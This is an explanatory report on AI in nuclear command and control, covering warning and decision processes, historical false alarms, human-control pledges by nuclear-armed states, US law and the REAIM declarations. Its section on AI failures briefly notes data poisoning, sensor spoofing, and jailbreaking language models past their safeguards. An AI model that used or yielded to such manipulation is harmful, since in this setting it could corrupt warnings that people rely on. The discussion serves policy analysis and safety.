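# Ethical guidelines for AI in nuclear command: accountability, transparency and decision-making standards

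## What is nuclear command and control, and where does AI enter it?

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures and equipment that warn a state of attack, help its leaders decide whether to use nuclear weapons and transmit the order. Ethical guidelines for artificial intelligence (AI) in nuclear command are the principles, policies and proposed rules on how far a nuclear-armed state may rely on AI for these tasks. Each of the nine nuclear-armed states has its own version of NC3.

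The American nuclear command and control system is the best documented. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that it comprises 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems, many of which the Department of Defense is now replacing. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes how it grew piece by piece, from Arctic radar stations that watched for Soviet bombers in the 1950s to infrared satellites in the 1970s, with its last significant upgrade in the 1980s. According to *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), Russia also runs a vast Cold War system, China has a simpler one with less old hardware to work around, and India and Pakistan keep their command hubs close to the political leadership. There is little public evidence about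 AI in any of these systems, so most of what follows concerns the United States.

Nuclear command and control is designed around two competing aims. A nuclear weapon must always work when the president orders its use, and it must never launch or detonate without that order. Cortino and Murphy call this the "always/never" requirement. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, uses the military's terms "positive control" for the assurance that an order will take effect and "negative control" for the assurance that nothing else will set a weapon off.

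An extra lock or a second key lowers the chance of an unauthorized launch, but it also adds a point at which a genuine order can fail or be delayed too long. Most American nuclear weapons carry electronic locks called permissive action links, and Hays notes that their designers slowed the arming process on purpose. Keeping missiles ready to launch within minutes protects them from destruction in a surprise attack, but leaves less time to discover that an alarm was false. AI software that reads sensors faster might keep a genuine order from coming too late, but it might also cause a false alarm.

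### Rules, learning and language models

Whether NC3 already uses AI depends on how AI is defined. A rule-based program follows instructions that engineers wrote in advance, such as to report a launch if a heat source exceeds a set brightness and climbs along a certain kind of path. The same input always gives the same output, and an engineer can trace why. A machine-learning program derives its own patterns from examples, such as thousands of recorded radar tracks labeled "missile" or "not missile", and no one writes down the resulting rule. Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, are machine-learning systems trained on enormous quantities of text that generate new text in response to requests.

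Rule-based automation is as old as NC3. In the 1950s, the SAGE air defense network used large computers to process radar data and guide interceptors. The first missile-warning radars filtered clutter from their returns, and the satellites of the 1970s picked out missile plumes by their infrared signature. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) notes that nuclear planners have historically preferred systems whose reasoning they could predict and verify. Missile warning still relies on rule-based automation.

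It is uncertain how much further the United States has gone. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) reports on a February 2025 workshop of 30 specialists from government, research institutes and philanthropy. It concludes that the United States uses "classic", rule-based AI at several points, including to merge early-warning data, and is probably exploring machine learning. It was unclear whether the United States is considering generative AI, which includes language models. Because the workshop was unclassified, these conclusions are informed judgments.

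### From the sensor to the alarm

If another state fired intercontinental missiles at the United States, they would arrive in about 30 minutes. Hays puts the warning time at 15 to 30 minutes for such an attack, and at only a few minutes for some submarine-launched or regional missiles.

Cortino and Murphy write that satellites detect the heat of a missile's rocket motors within minutes of liftoff, and ground radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom then track the missile in mid-flight. Requiring two kinds of sensor that rely on different physical effects is called dual phenomenology. Computers first sort the data and people interpret the result, an arrangement that *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) calls semi-automated. A warning team in Colorado, home of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), then has three minutes to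 decide whether the missile is real, according to a broadcast by Ideastream Public Media (2017) that drew on Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a critic of the system.

Machine learning comes closest to nuclear use at this stage. NORAD's data-fusion tool, Pathfinder, merges the output of more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture. Operators used to work from separate systems, and Mishra and Reiner report that operators now assess threats faster. But NORAD also watches for aircraft and cruise missiles, and the public description does not establish that Pathfinder is used to judge whether a ballistic missile attack is under way.

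Other projects are at an earlier stage. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks. In 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, announced plans for a tool that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss. Agahi describes both projects and two proposals: comparing the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, and using unusual readings to identify a broken sensor.

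The case for such tools is that they could allow more time to deliberate. Hays argues that if AI made the warning clearer sooner, more people could confer for longer before anyone had to decide. Some participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop feared instead that quick machine analysis would encourage quick decisions and speed up the whole conflict. Both effects are plausible, but there is little evidence for either. Better sensors can help identify a launch from its physical signs, but deciding whether it is an attack also requires knowledge of the political and military situation, which, as Agahi observes, an AI system may lack.

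On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD and other American command posts falsely showed a large Soviet missile attack because someone had fed data from a training exercise into the live warning computers. Officers convened a threat assessment conference. Fighter aircraft took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. Within minutes, staff checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles, and the alarm never advanced to the next level of conference.

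On September 26, 1983, a new Soviet satellite system signaled that one missile, and then four more, had been launched from the United States. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction to his superiors because he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles and he did not yet trust the new system. Ground radar later confirmed that no missiles were coming. Investigators found that the satellite's software had misidentified sunlight reflecting off high clouds as rocket exhaust.

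Neither incident involved machine learning, but a learning system could fail in the same two ways. It could correctly process wrong input, as the computers did in 1979, or misread real input in conditions its designers had not foreseen, as the software did in 1983.

### The conference and the choice

If the alarm appears to be real, the Pentagon's command center sets up an emergency conference. According to the Congressional Research Service (2021), the president hears from the defense secretary and senior officers, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. These advisers describe the possible attack, and the head of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the nuclear forces, explains the options for retaliation to the president, who alone decides whether to use them. Hays writes that each conference follows a script so that information moves quickly and decisions are recorded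 accurately.

Blair, also interviewed by The Japan Times (2017), said the president would have at most ten minutes to decide. That limit applies only if the president wants to launch land-based missiles before incoming warheads can destroy them in their silos. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) describes other circumstances in which a president would have hours or days, and notes that declining to launch is always an option. The United States is deliberately vague about whether it would retaliate on warning, after the first detonations, or after absorbing the whole attack.

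The options come from a library of prepared plans, which STRATCOM can adapt during a crisis. AI could add decision support here, meaning tools that sort information, forecast or suggest options for a human who decides. Hays imagines a tool similar to a war game that would run in near real time, model how an adversary might react to each American move and suggest choices that advisers had not considered. Saltini and colleagues describe another possible tool, targeting software that would reorder its priorities as new intelligence arrived.

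Official US statements have moved toward using AI to support decisions. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's main statement of nuclear policy, mentioned only new technology for "information display and data analysis". In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then STRATCOM's commander, told the Senate that the command will use AI and machine learning "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". But Hays finds no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop also thought much of the NC3 equipment was too old to run AI.

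The use of language models is the most speculative part of the subject. OpenAI has given cleared researchers at the three American nuclear weapons laboratories access to its reasoning models, and Anthropic has a classified project with the Department of Energy to evaluate what its Claude model can do in the nuclear domain and what risks it poses. Saltini and colleagues take these partnerships and STRATCOM's statements as signs that advanced AI is very likely being integrated into NC3. That inference goes further than the evidence, because the laboratories design and maintain weapons and do research but do not run the warning system or carry launch orders.

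AI seems more likely to enter nuclear command indirectly, through conventional military programs. Many NC3 systems serve both conventional and nuclear missions, an overlap specialists call entanglement, and AI is spreading quickly on the conventional side. Agahi reports that American forces used it to analyze intelligence and identify targets during the 2026 war against Iran. A program that the military adopts for conventional operations could shape what nuclear commanders see without anyone having decided that it should.

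### The order and its execution

A military aide who follows the president everywhere carries the "football", a briefcase with war plans and communications equipment. To give an order, the president chooses an option and proves his identity with codes from a card. The Pentagon's command center turns the decision into an Emergency Action Message, a short encrypted order, and sends it over several channels at once, including satellites, radio and aircraft whose very low frequency signals can reach submerged submarines. Crews check the message against sealed codes they already hold. Two people must each confirm the order and carry out their part.

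Official timings are secret, but Blair estimated that the first missiles would leave their silos about five minutes after the president's decision, and the first submarine missiles would launch after about fifteen. A missile cannot be recalled after launch.

Much of the transmission is automatic, while people authenticate the order and turn the keys. Hays suggests that AI could spot forged or abnormal messages and route traffic around jamming or damage faster than any operator. The documented steps toward these uses are modest. In July 2025, the Space Force awarded a $2.8 billion contract for the next generation of nuclear communications satellites, whose design leaves room to add AI later. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has worked on software that defends military networks by itself. Hays describes only possible uses of AI in the final arming of a weapon, and he warns that software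 built for speed would work against locks meant to cause delay.

The least disputed uses of AI fall outside the half hour. Mishra and Reiner describe programs that predict equipment failures from past maintenance data. The workshop participants broadly agreed that AI for maintenance carries little risk and could make the weapons safer. An error there usually wastes money or time, and people can check the output before acting on it.

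### In, on and out of the loop

Discussions of these uses usually focus on the human's role in the decision. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person authorizes the action. The American launch procedure works this way, and it still would if software drafted the options, as long as the president had to choose and the crews had to turn their keys.

With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. An example would be a communications network that rerouted nuclear messages around damage while an operator watched. Hays rates such a network a medium risk because the new route might accidentally leave out someone who should take part in the decision.

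With the human out of the loop, the system acts and no one can intervene. The extreme case would be a machine that detected nuclear explosions and launched a retaliatory strike on its own, which the Soviet Union considered building.

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, the standard example of partly automated retaliation. The journalist David Hoffman reconstructed its history in *The Dead Hand* (2009), largely from the accounts of people who had worked on it. Soviet leaders feared that an American strike would kill them before they could give an order. Perimeter, which entered service in 1985, was meant to make retaliation possible even then. In a crisis they could switch it on, and it would monitor whether sensors were registering nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and whether the links to the high command still worked. If there were explosions and the links had failed, authority to launch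 would pass to a small crew of officers in a deep bunker. The crew could then fire command rockets, which would fly across the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

According to Hoffman, the designers considered a fully automatic version, but the leadership chose to keep the crew, so Perimeter had a human in the loop. Yet machines would have determined that the conditions for retaliation existed, and a few officers underground, cut off from everyone else, would have had little way to check. Russian commanders have since said that the system remains in service. The United States also had command rockets, which could broadcast launch orders if other links failed, but it is not known to have built anything that transferred authority based on sensor readings.

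### How AI systems fail

Scarce training data is a weakness of current AI that matters for every task nuclear planners might give it. No state has ever launched a nuclear missile attack, so a learning system would have to study tests, space launches and simulations. Specialists at the workshop gave this problem particular weight. They considered AI most useful where real data and clear measures of success exist, and most dangerous in high-stakes work without them.

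Learning systems are also brittle, meaning they can perform very well in situations like those in their training and then fail abruptly in one that differs. Simpler software failed in much the same way in 1983, when the Soviet early-warning system mistook sunlight reflected off clouds for missile launches.

Language models can make false statements in the same fluent, confident style as true ones, so an invented troop movement in an intelligence summary would look no different from a real one.

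Large neural networks are opaque. Their outputs come from calculations across many layers, and even the engineers who built the system often cannot explain a particular answer in terms a commander could weigh. The problem is worse if the commander has automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence should raise doubt.

Finally, an adversary can tamper with these systems. It might corrupt the training data, a technique called data poisoning, or feed the sensors a signal designed to cause a wrong classification. Carefully worded requests can also get language models to ignore their safeguards, and according to the workshop report, hackers can do this to supposedly secure models almost instantly. A nuclear-armed rival has strong reason to look for such weaknesses, and it could wait until a crisis to use one.

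## What have nuclear-armed states promised about human control?

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly endorsed human control of nuclear weapons. Some of their promises cover only a leader's final choice, while others also cover the warnings and advice the leader receives. The Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, collects these statements in its fact sheet *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026. The fact sheet has no entry for Israel or North Korea.

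In January 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body set up by the US Congress, recommended that key states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". The earliest national statement on the association's list is Britain's, from June 2022. A month later France, the United Kingdom and the United States wrote a joint paper for a review conference of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). The treaty recognizes those three countries, China and Russia as nuclear-weapon states.

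In *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. They described this as consistent with long-standing policy, so the promise did not commit them to any change. They also promised procedures that give leaders enough time to gather information in a crisis. The three governments proposed that the whole conference endorse these points, but it ended without an agreed document.

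| State | Date and document | Key phrase | Part of the process covered | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | June 2022, Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | Political authority over the weapons; no stage named | Government policy |
| France, United Kingdom, United States | July 2022, joint paper for the NPT conference | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on use | Warning, advice, decision, transmission and launch | Political commitment |
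| United States | October 2022, Nuclear Posture Review | A human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions | The same stages, for starting and ending nuclear use | Executive policy |
| United States | December 2024, section 1638 of the defense authorization act | "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Carrying out an order; also weapon functions and the validation of orders | Statute, but only a declaration of policy |
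| United States | May 2026, report to the NPT conference | A human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions" | Warning, advice, decision, transmission and launch | Political commitment |
| China, United States | November 2024, Biden–Xi meeting | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision only | Political commitment |
| China | November 2025, arms control white paper | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" | Weapons systems in general; no stage named | Government policy |
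| Russia | Spring 2026, report to the NPT conference | "decisive human involvement and judgment in the field of nuclear weapons" | Nuclear weapons in general; no stage named | Political commitment |
| India | February 2026, statement to the Conference on Disarmament | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Decisions, including some short of use | Political commitment |
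| Pakistan | 2025, submission to the United Nations | Support for "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | The decision to use | Support for a principle |
| Israel | No statement found | None | None | None |
| North Korea | No statement found | None | None | None |

France has no national formula of its own on the list. Its report to the 2026 NPT conference refers back to the joint paper.

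Israel does not officially acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so a promise about how it controls them would amount to an admission. North Korea's law on its nuclear forces, adopted in September 2022, gives Kim Jong Un sole command. It also provides for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command system. The law does not specify whether a machine would trigger that strike or officers would follow standing orders.

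### How much of the process each promise covers

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made the narrowest of the promises when they met in Peru on November 16, 2024. The White House summary, quoted in RBC-Ukraine's *Biden and Xi agree* (2024), refers only to "the decision to use nuclear weapons". Read literally, that wording allows both governments to automate the analysis of warnings, the drafting of options and the transmission of orders, as long as a person decides whether to use the weapons.

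The joint Western wording is broader because "informing" covers early warning and decision support, and "executing" covers transmission and launch. The Biden administration repeated the phrase in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review and applied it to decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use, so an order to stop also needs a human in the loop.

When the Trump administration restated the policy in May 2026, it promised a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions, but left out the 2022 phrase "all actions critical to". A strict reader could find the new version weaker, because one person somewhere in the warning process might now be enough, whereas the 2022 text called for a human at every critical action. One could also read it as broader, since it is no longer limited to "critical" actions. The Arms Control Association treats the restatement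 as a reaffirmation, and there is no public sign that the administration intended a change.

China has affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it has not endorsed the joint paper's wider wording on informing and executing that decision. In September 2024 officials from nearly 100 countries met in Seoul for a summit on responsible military AI and adopted a nonbinding "Blueprint for Action" that repeats the wider wording. France, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States endorsed it. China did not sign, according to Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024), yet two months later Xi affirmed human control over the decision itself. China may want to remain free to use AI for warning and advice. But the Blueprint covered military AI as a whole, so China may have objected to another part of it.

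China's 2025 white paper states that humans must bear "the ultimate responsibility" and that relevant weapons systems must stay under human control. This statement is hard to apply to nuclear command because it does not mention nuclear weapons, and an early-warning computer is not a weapons system in the ordinary sense.

Russia's statement is broad and vague. In its report to the NPT conference, Russia promises "decisive" human involvement and strict control by its highest military and political leaders, according to an English version quoted in Strategic Simplicity's newsletter analysis, *Messages from Moscow* (2026). Russia calls this approach "an absolute constant". The promise is difficult to reconcile with Perimeter, the Soviet-built retaliation system meant for when those leaders can no longer exercise control. Russia could answer that its leaders would exercise control in advance by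 switching the system on.

The British strategy of June 2022 promises human political control "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". The government allowed for AI in those systems and committed itself only on who holds authority over the weapons. India's phrase, "decisions regarding nuclear weapons", could cover choices short of use, such as raising the alert level or moving warheads, though India has not said what the phrase covers. Pakistan supported "meaningful human control" as a principle and urged all nuclear-weapon states to endorse it, but did not describe its own practice. Russia has opposed putting the phrase "meaningful human control" into international agreements.

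### One warning system under two wordings

Suppose a state installs an AI system that ranks every alert from its satellites and radars by how likely it is to be a real attack. Officers see the highest-ranked alert first, and the lowest-ranked ones go into a log that someone reads at the end of the shift. The system doesn't launch or recommend anything, but its mistakes matter because it could put a reflection of sunlight at the top of the list or a real launch in the log.

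The Biden–Xi wording does not restrict this alert-ranking system. The president still decides whether to use nuclear weapons, so the state keeps its promise even if nobody supervises the ranking and no officer can find out why one alert outranked another.

Under the joint Western wording, the state would first have to decide whether ranking alerts is "critical to informing" the decision. It could argue that it is not, because officers can still consult the sensors directly and a second type of sensor must still confirm an attack. That argument is weak when a warning team has three minutes to judge an alarm. The team has little time to look beyond what the screen shows first, so the ranking strongly influences what the president hears.

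If the ranking is critical, it needs human control and involvement, but the three governments did not define either term. They might mean that an officer must approve each ranking before it takes effect, which would use up much of the time the system saved. They might instead mean that an officer watches the list and can reorder it, an arrangement known as a human on the loop. A government could even claim that its engineers exercised control when they tested the software and set its thresholds.

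The American definition of "in the loop" does not settle the matter, because the Department of Defense adopted it in 2012 for weapons that need "human operator selection and authorization to engage specific targets", and a ranking system does not engage targets. Past practice is a better guide. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) notes that people in nuclear command have historically verified and analyzed machine reports, handled technical faults and made the launch decisions. By that standard, officers would have to examine the underlying alerts as well as the ranked list.

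The same analysis proposes a more definite rule, which engineers could design to. States would separate early-warning systems from the systems that authorize nuclear use, and a person would have to carry information from one to the other. The ranking could appear on an officer's screen but could not feed directly into the systems that authorize a launch.

The wide wording therefore does not forbid the ranking system or specify how to supervise it, but unlike the Biden–Xi wording, it gives legislators and other governments grounds to ask who checks the ranking and how.

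### Section 1638

*FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* is the only one of these statements enacted by a legislature. The U.S. Congress passes a defense authorization act every year to set military policy and approve spending levels, and President Biden signed the fiscal 2025 act in December 2024. Section 1638 addresses AI and nuclear deterrence in two short subsections.

Subsection (a) is a "sense of Congress", a formal opinion without legal force. Congress wrote that AI could strengthen the security of strategic communications and early-warning networks, make planning more efficient and improve the computer models that help maintain the stockpile. It added that AI must not make the country's most critical strategic assets easier to compromise.

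In subsection (b), Congress declared it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It listed three ways AI could do so: by interfering with how the weapons function, with how crews validate messages from their commanders, or with the principle that carrying out a presidential decision requires "positive human actions". A positive action is something a person must do, such as turning a key. On that reading, software that launched a missile unless an operator objected in time would violate the policy, because failing to object is not an action.

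Very little in the section binds anyone. Congress enacted subsection (b), so no president can repeal it by issuing new guidance, as a president could with a posture review. But Congress wrote "should" rather than "shall", and it gave no official a duty, set no deadline, asked for no report, withheld no money and provided no penalty. An official who ignored the policy would still probably face hard questions from the armed services committees, and perhaps a cut in funding. Several members of Congress have proposed bills that would go further and forbid autonomous launch.

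The posture review of 2022 had already set a policy on AI in nuclear command for the executive branch, and section 1638 cannot ensure human control because it declares a policy without imposing duties. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, by Encode, a campaign group that helped develop the provision, nevertheless presents the section as the country's first such policy and as a measure that "ensures" human control. Encode's reading that the section allows AI in early warning is better supported. None of the three named safeguards concerns the assessment of warnings, so the AI system that ranks alerts would probably be consistent with section 1638. On the assessment of warnings, Congress asked for less than the executive branch had already promised.

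The safeguard on human action also has a gap. It applies to the execution of "decisions by the President", so it would not cover a machine that launched without a presidential decision. It would be hard to argue, however, that such a machine left the integrity of nuclear safeguards intact.

### How much weight the promises can carry

The governments that made these promises all accept that a person, rather than a machine, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. None has renounced AI in early warning or decision support, defined human control or offered other states a way to verify its compliance. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini, 2023) drew on confidential dialogues among experts from the five NPT nuclear-weapon states. It found that all five supported keeping humans in the loop, but that it was unclear how far they agreed on what this meant. All five also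 saw value in using AI to detect threats early and support decisions.

There are reasons to take the statements seriously. The American promise has outlasted the administration that made it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review* reports that the Pentagon plans no new review. That could have left the standing of the 2022 text in doubt, but the Trump administration then restated its central promise in May 2026. Russia made a similar statement the same year. *Messages from Moscow* describes it as the first Russian statement of this kind known to its author, and as encouraging, particularly because Russia and the other NPT nuclear-weapon states had opposed a UN resolution on the subject a few months before.

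A public declaration can legally bind a state. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France had bound itself by announcing publicly that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The court looked for an intention to be bound, and the UN's International Law Commission has since concluded that such a declaration must also be clear and specific. Unlike France's promise to stop atmospheric tests, a promise of "human control" probably doesn't meet that standard, because two governments could run very different systems and both claim to have kept the promise.

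The promises also require states to give up almost nothing, because leaders already have strong reasons to keep the final decision. For the same reason, rivals learn almost nothing about a state's plans from such a promise. Limiting AI in warning and advice would be a greater sacrifice, because faster analysis seems most useful at those stages. China, India, Pakistan and Russia have made no specific national promise about those stages, although Pakistan endorsed the Seoul Blueprint.

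A government can also withdraw a unilateral policy as easily as it announced it. In August, the Arms Control Association (2026) reported that the Pentagon was planning to revise its guidance on nuclear use to give tactical weapons a larger role. The reported changes do not concern human control, but an administration could change its policy on human control in the same way.

The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), updated two years after the Peru meeting, found it unclear whether the United States or China had taken any step to carry out the Biden–Xi statement.

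Donald Trump and Xi reached a further understanding in Shenzhen in November 2026. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons or define "major". He also spoke of humans being "involved" in decisions that AI makes, which is weaker than humans making the decisions. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

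On November 19, at the same gathering, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable, and Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) does not list AI among the main points.

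In September, the United States and China agreed to create a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They could use the channel to start defining their terms, but they have not announced whether it will cover AI in nuclear command.

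## Which ethical frameworks have been proposed, and what do they require?

Ethical frameworks for military AI are meant to provide guidance that a promise of human control lacks, such as how an engineer should build a warning system and how far an officer should trust one. Governments wrote most of them for armed forces in general, so they apply to nuclear command only because it is part of the military. Research institutes have written a few others specifically for nuclear weapons. None of the frameworks is a treaty or a statute.

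### The American principles

In February 2020 the US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI: responsibility, equity, traceability, reliability and governability. NATO adopted a very similar set the following year, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note published for the American Society of International Law.

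Under the responsibility principle, staff must use appropriate judgment and care, and they remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI. The equity principle requires deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias. In missile warning, for example, a program trained mostly on one country's missile tests could be consistently worse at recognizing another country's launches.

Traceability requires that the relevant staff understand how a system works and can audit its methods, data sources and documentation. Reliability requires the department to give each system explicit, well-defined uses and test it for those uses throughout its service life. A program tested for sorting old radar records would therefore need new tests before it sorted live warnings. Governability requires engineers to design each system to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to ensure that people can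 switch it off if it misbehaves.

The principles do not mention nuclear weapons. They gained some practical force in January 2023, when the Department of Defense revised its directive on autonomous weapons to require that any AI in weapon systems be consistent with them. The requirement covers only weapon systems, so it may not apply to early-warning computers.

### The Political Declaration and its nuclear clause

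The State Department turned the principles into a proposal for other countries in February 2023, at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague. Its draft Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy listed twelve practices. One was human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. The wording was nearly the same as in the 2022 joint paper by France, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* called the nuclear practice a "cardinal proposal" of the draft. No other state publicly endorsed the draft.

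After negotiating with other governments, the United States released a revised text in November 2023 that attracted far more support. Thirty-two states had endorsed it by November 1, and *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023) put the number at 47 later that month. More than 50 had joined by March 2024.

Negotiators dropped the nuclear clause, and the final text does not mention nuclear weapons. Depp (2024) compared the two versions in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* and wrote that many signatories were reluctant to agree to limits on nuclear weapons because they thought this would legitimize the weapons. If Depp is right, governments that dislike nuclear weapons removed a restriction on them. His account is brief and doesn't name any of those governments.

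The other changes were small, and several made the text slightly stronger. Under the February draft, defense personnel should be able to audit how developers had built a system, and the November version added that the methods and data must be transparent to them. The negotiators also specified that training should address automation bias, and that states should take "proactive" rather than "deliberate" steps against bias. They cut the twelve practices to ten by dropping the nuclear clause and moving a promise of continued discussion into a separate list of commitments.

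The Declaration still applies to nuclear warning software, because it covers military AI generally, with no exception for nuclear forces. In their commentary *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), Shawn Steene, a Pentagon official who helped develop the Declaration, and Chris Jenks, a military lawyer, explain that the Declaration covers decision support for leaders at every level and the merging of surveillance data. States that endorse it should therefore have senior officials oversee the development and deployment of a nuclear warning tool, and test it more rigorously the worse its failure would be. But they no longer promise to keep people involved in every critical action.

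The commentary also shows that the Declaration's paragraph calling for senior officials to oversee development and deployment leaves out use. The right to audit belongs only to a state's own defense personnel, and Steene and Jenks make clear that the drafters did not intend to give it to anyone else.

The Declaration's advice on switching off a faulty system is hard to apply to early warning. Steene and Jenks give the example of software that monitors a space rocket and destroys it if something goes wrong, faster than a human controller could. Destroying the rocket is the safe choice, but if officers switch off a faulty warning tool during an alarm, they still have to judge the alarm, with less information. A nuclear version of this advice would need to specify what replaces the tool.

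### The clause returns and disappears again

The nuclear clause reappeared in the Seoul Blueprint of September 2024, the outcome of the second REAIM summit. Its text, REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, adds that the clause is "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons". This wording allowed governments to agree to the limit while still opposing nuclear weapons.

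Sixty-one states supported the Blueprint, according to the South Korean Foreign Ministry. The ministry says the Blueprint's other principles include compliance with international law, human responsibility and accountability, reliable systems, appropriate human involvement and better explainability. Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* reports that China refused to sign mainly because of the language on human involvement in decisions to use nuclear weapons.

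The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, on February 4 and 5, 2026. Its outcome document, REAIM's *Pathways to Action*, contains the most specific advice on accountability of any of the REAIM texts:

- States and individuals, rather than machines and algorithms, bear legal and ethical responsibility, and governments should avoid creating "accountability gaps".
- Armed forces should keep audit trails throughout a system's life and have a way to report incidents.
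- Commanders should set out clear chains of command, and governments should consider digital forensics and investigations after an operation.
- AI that supports decisions should not replace human judgment.

Its advice on transparency is weaker. States may exchange information about their policies, oversight arrangements and methods of legal review, but only voluntarily and where this is consistent with national security. The document also suggests visits to facilities and arrangements for communicating in a crisis. It does not mention nuclear weapons.

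Eighty-five states attended the summit, but only 35 signed the declaration that week, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. More joined later, and the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45 states. France, Pakistan and the United Kingdom are the only nuclear-armed states among them. The United States and China did not endorse it, though each had endorsed at least one of the two earlier REAIM texts.

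The Global Commission on REAIM, an expert body set up by the Dutch government, had recommended a legally binding agreement on human control over decisions to authorize nuclear use. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research school, finds the omission unsurprising because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. That would explain why they rejected a binding agreement, but it does not fully explain why even a nonbinding clause was dropped, since France, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States had all accepted one in Seoul.

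### Where the United States now stands

States that endorsed the Political Declaration held one plenary meeting and set up working groups, but Just Security reports that this process stopped after the Trump administration took office in 2025. That October, the United States voted against a UN resolution on responsible military AI that it had previously supported, arguing that it could lead to a "global governance regime". There is no public sign that the administration has formally withdrawn from the Declaration or reaffirmed it.

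The standing of the 2020 principles is also uncertain. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, issued a new AI strategy. It redefined "responsible AI" as using models without ideological "tuning" or usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. The secretary of war neither named nor expressly rescinded the five principles, but he ordered officials to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the strategy. He also created a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute, which could include the principles.

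The secretary wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He wants the department to be able to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. It would be hard to test a nuclear warning tool thoroughly in that time, but the unclassified text does not mention nuclear weapons, and it is unclear whether the department would apply that schedule to nuclear systems.

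In June 2026 President Trump signed a broader policy, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*. It requires military and intelligence AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it. Commanders and heads of agencies "remain responsible and accountable", but that sentence refers to obligations on free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy, and does not establish who would answer for a false missile warning. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* observes that the memorandum places accountability within the military chain of command rather than with external regulators.

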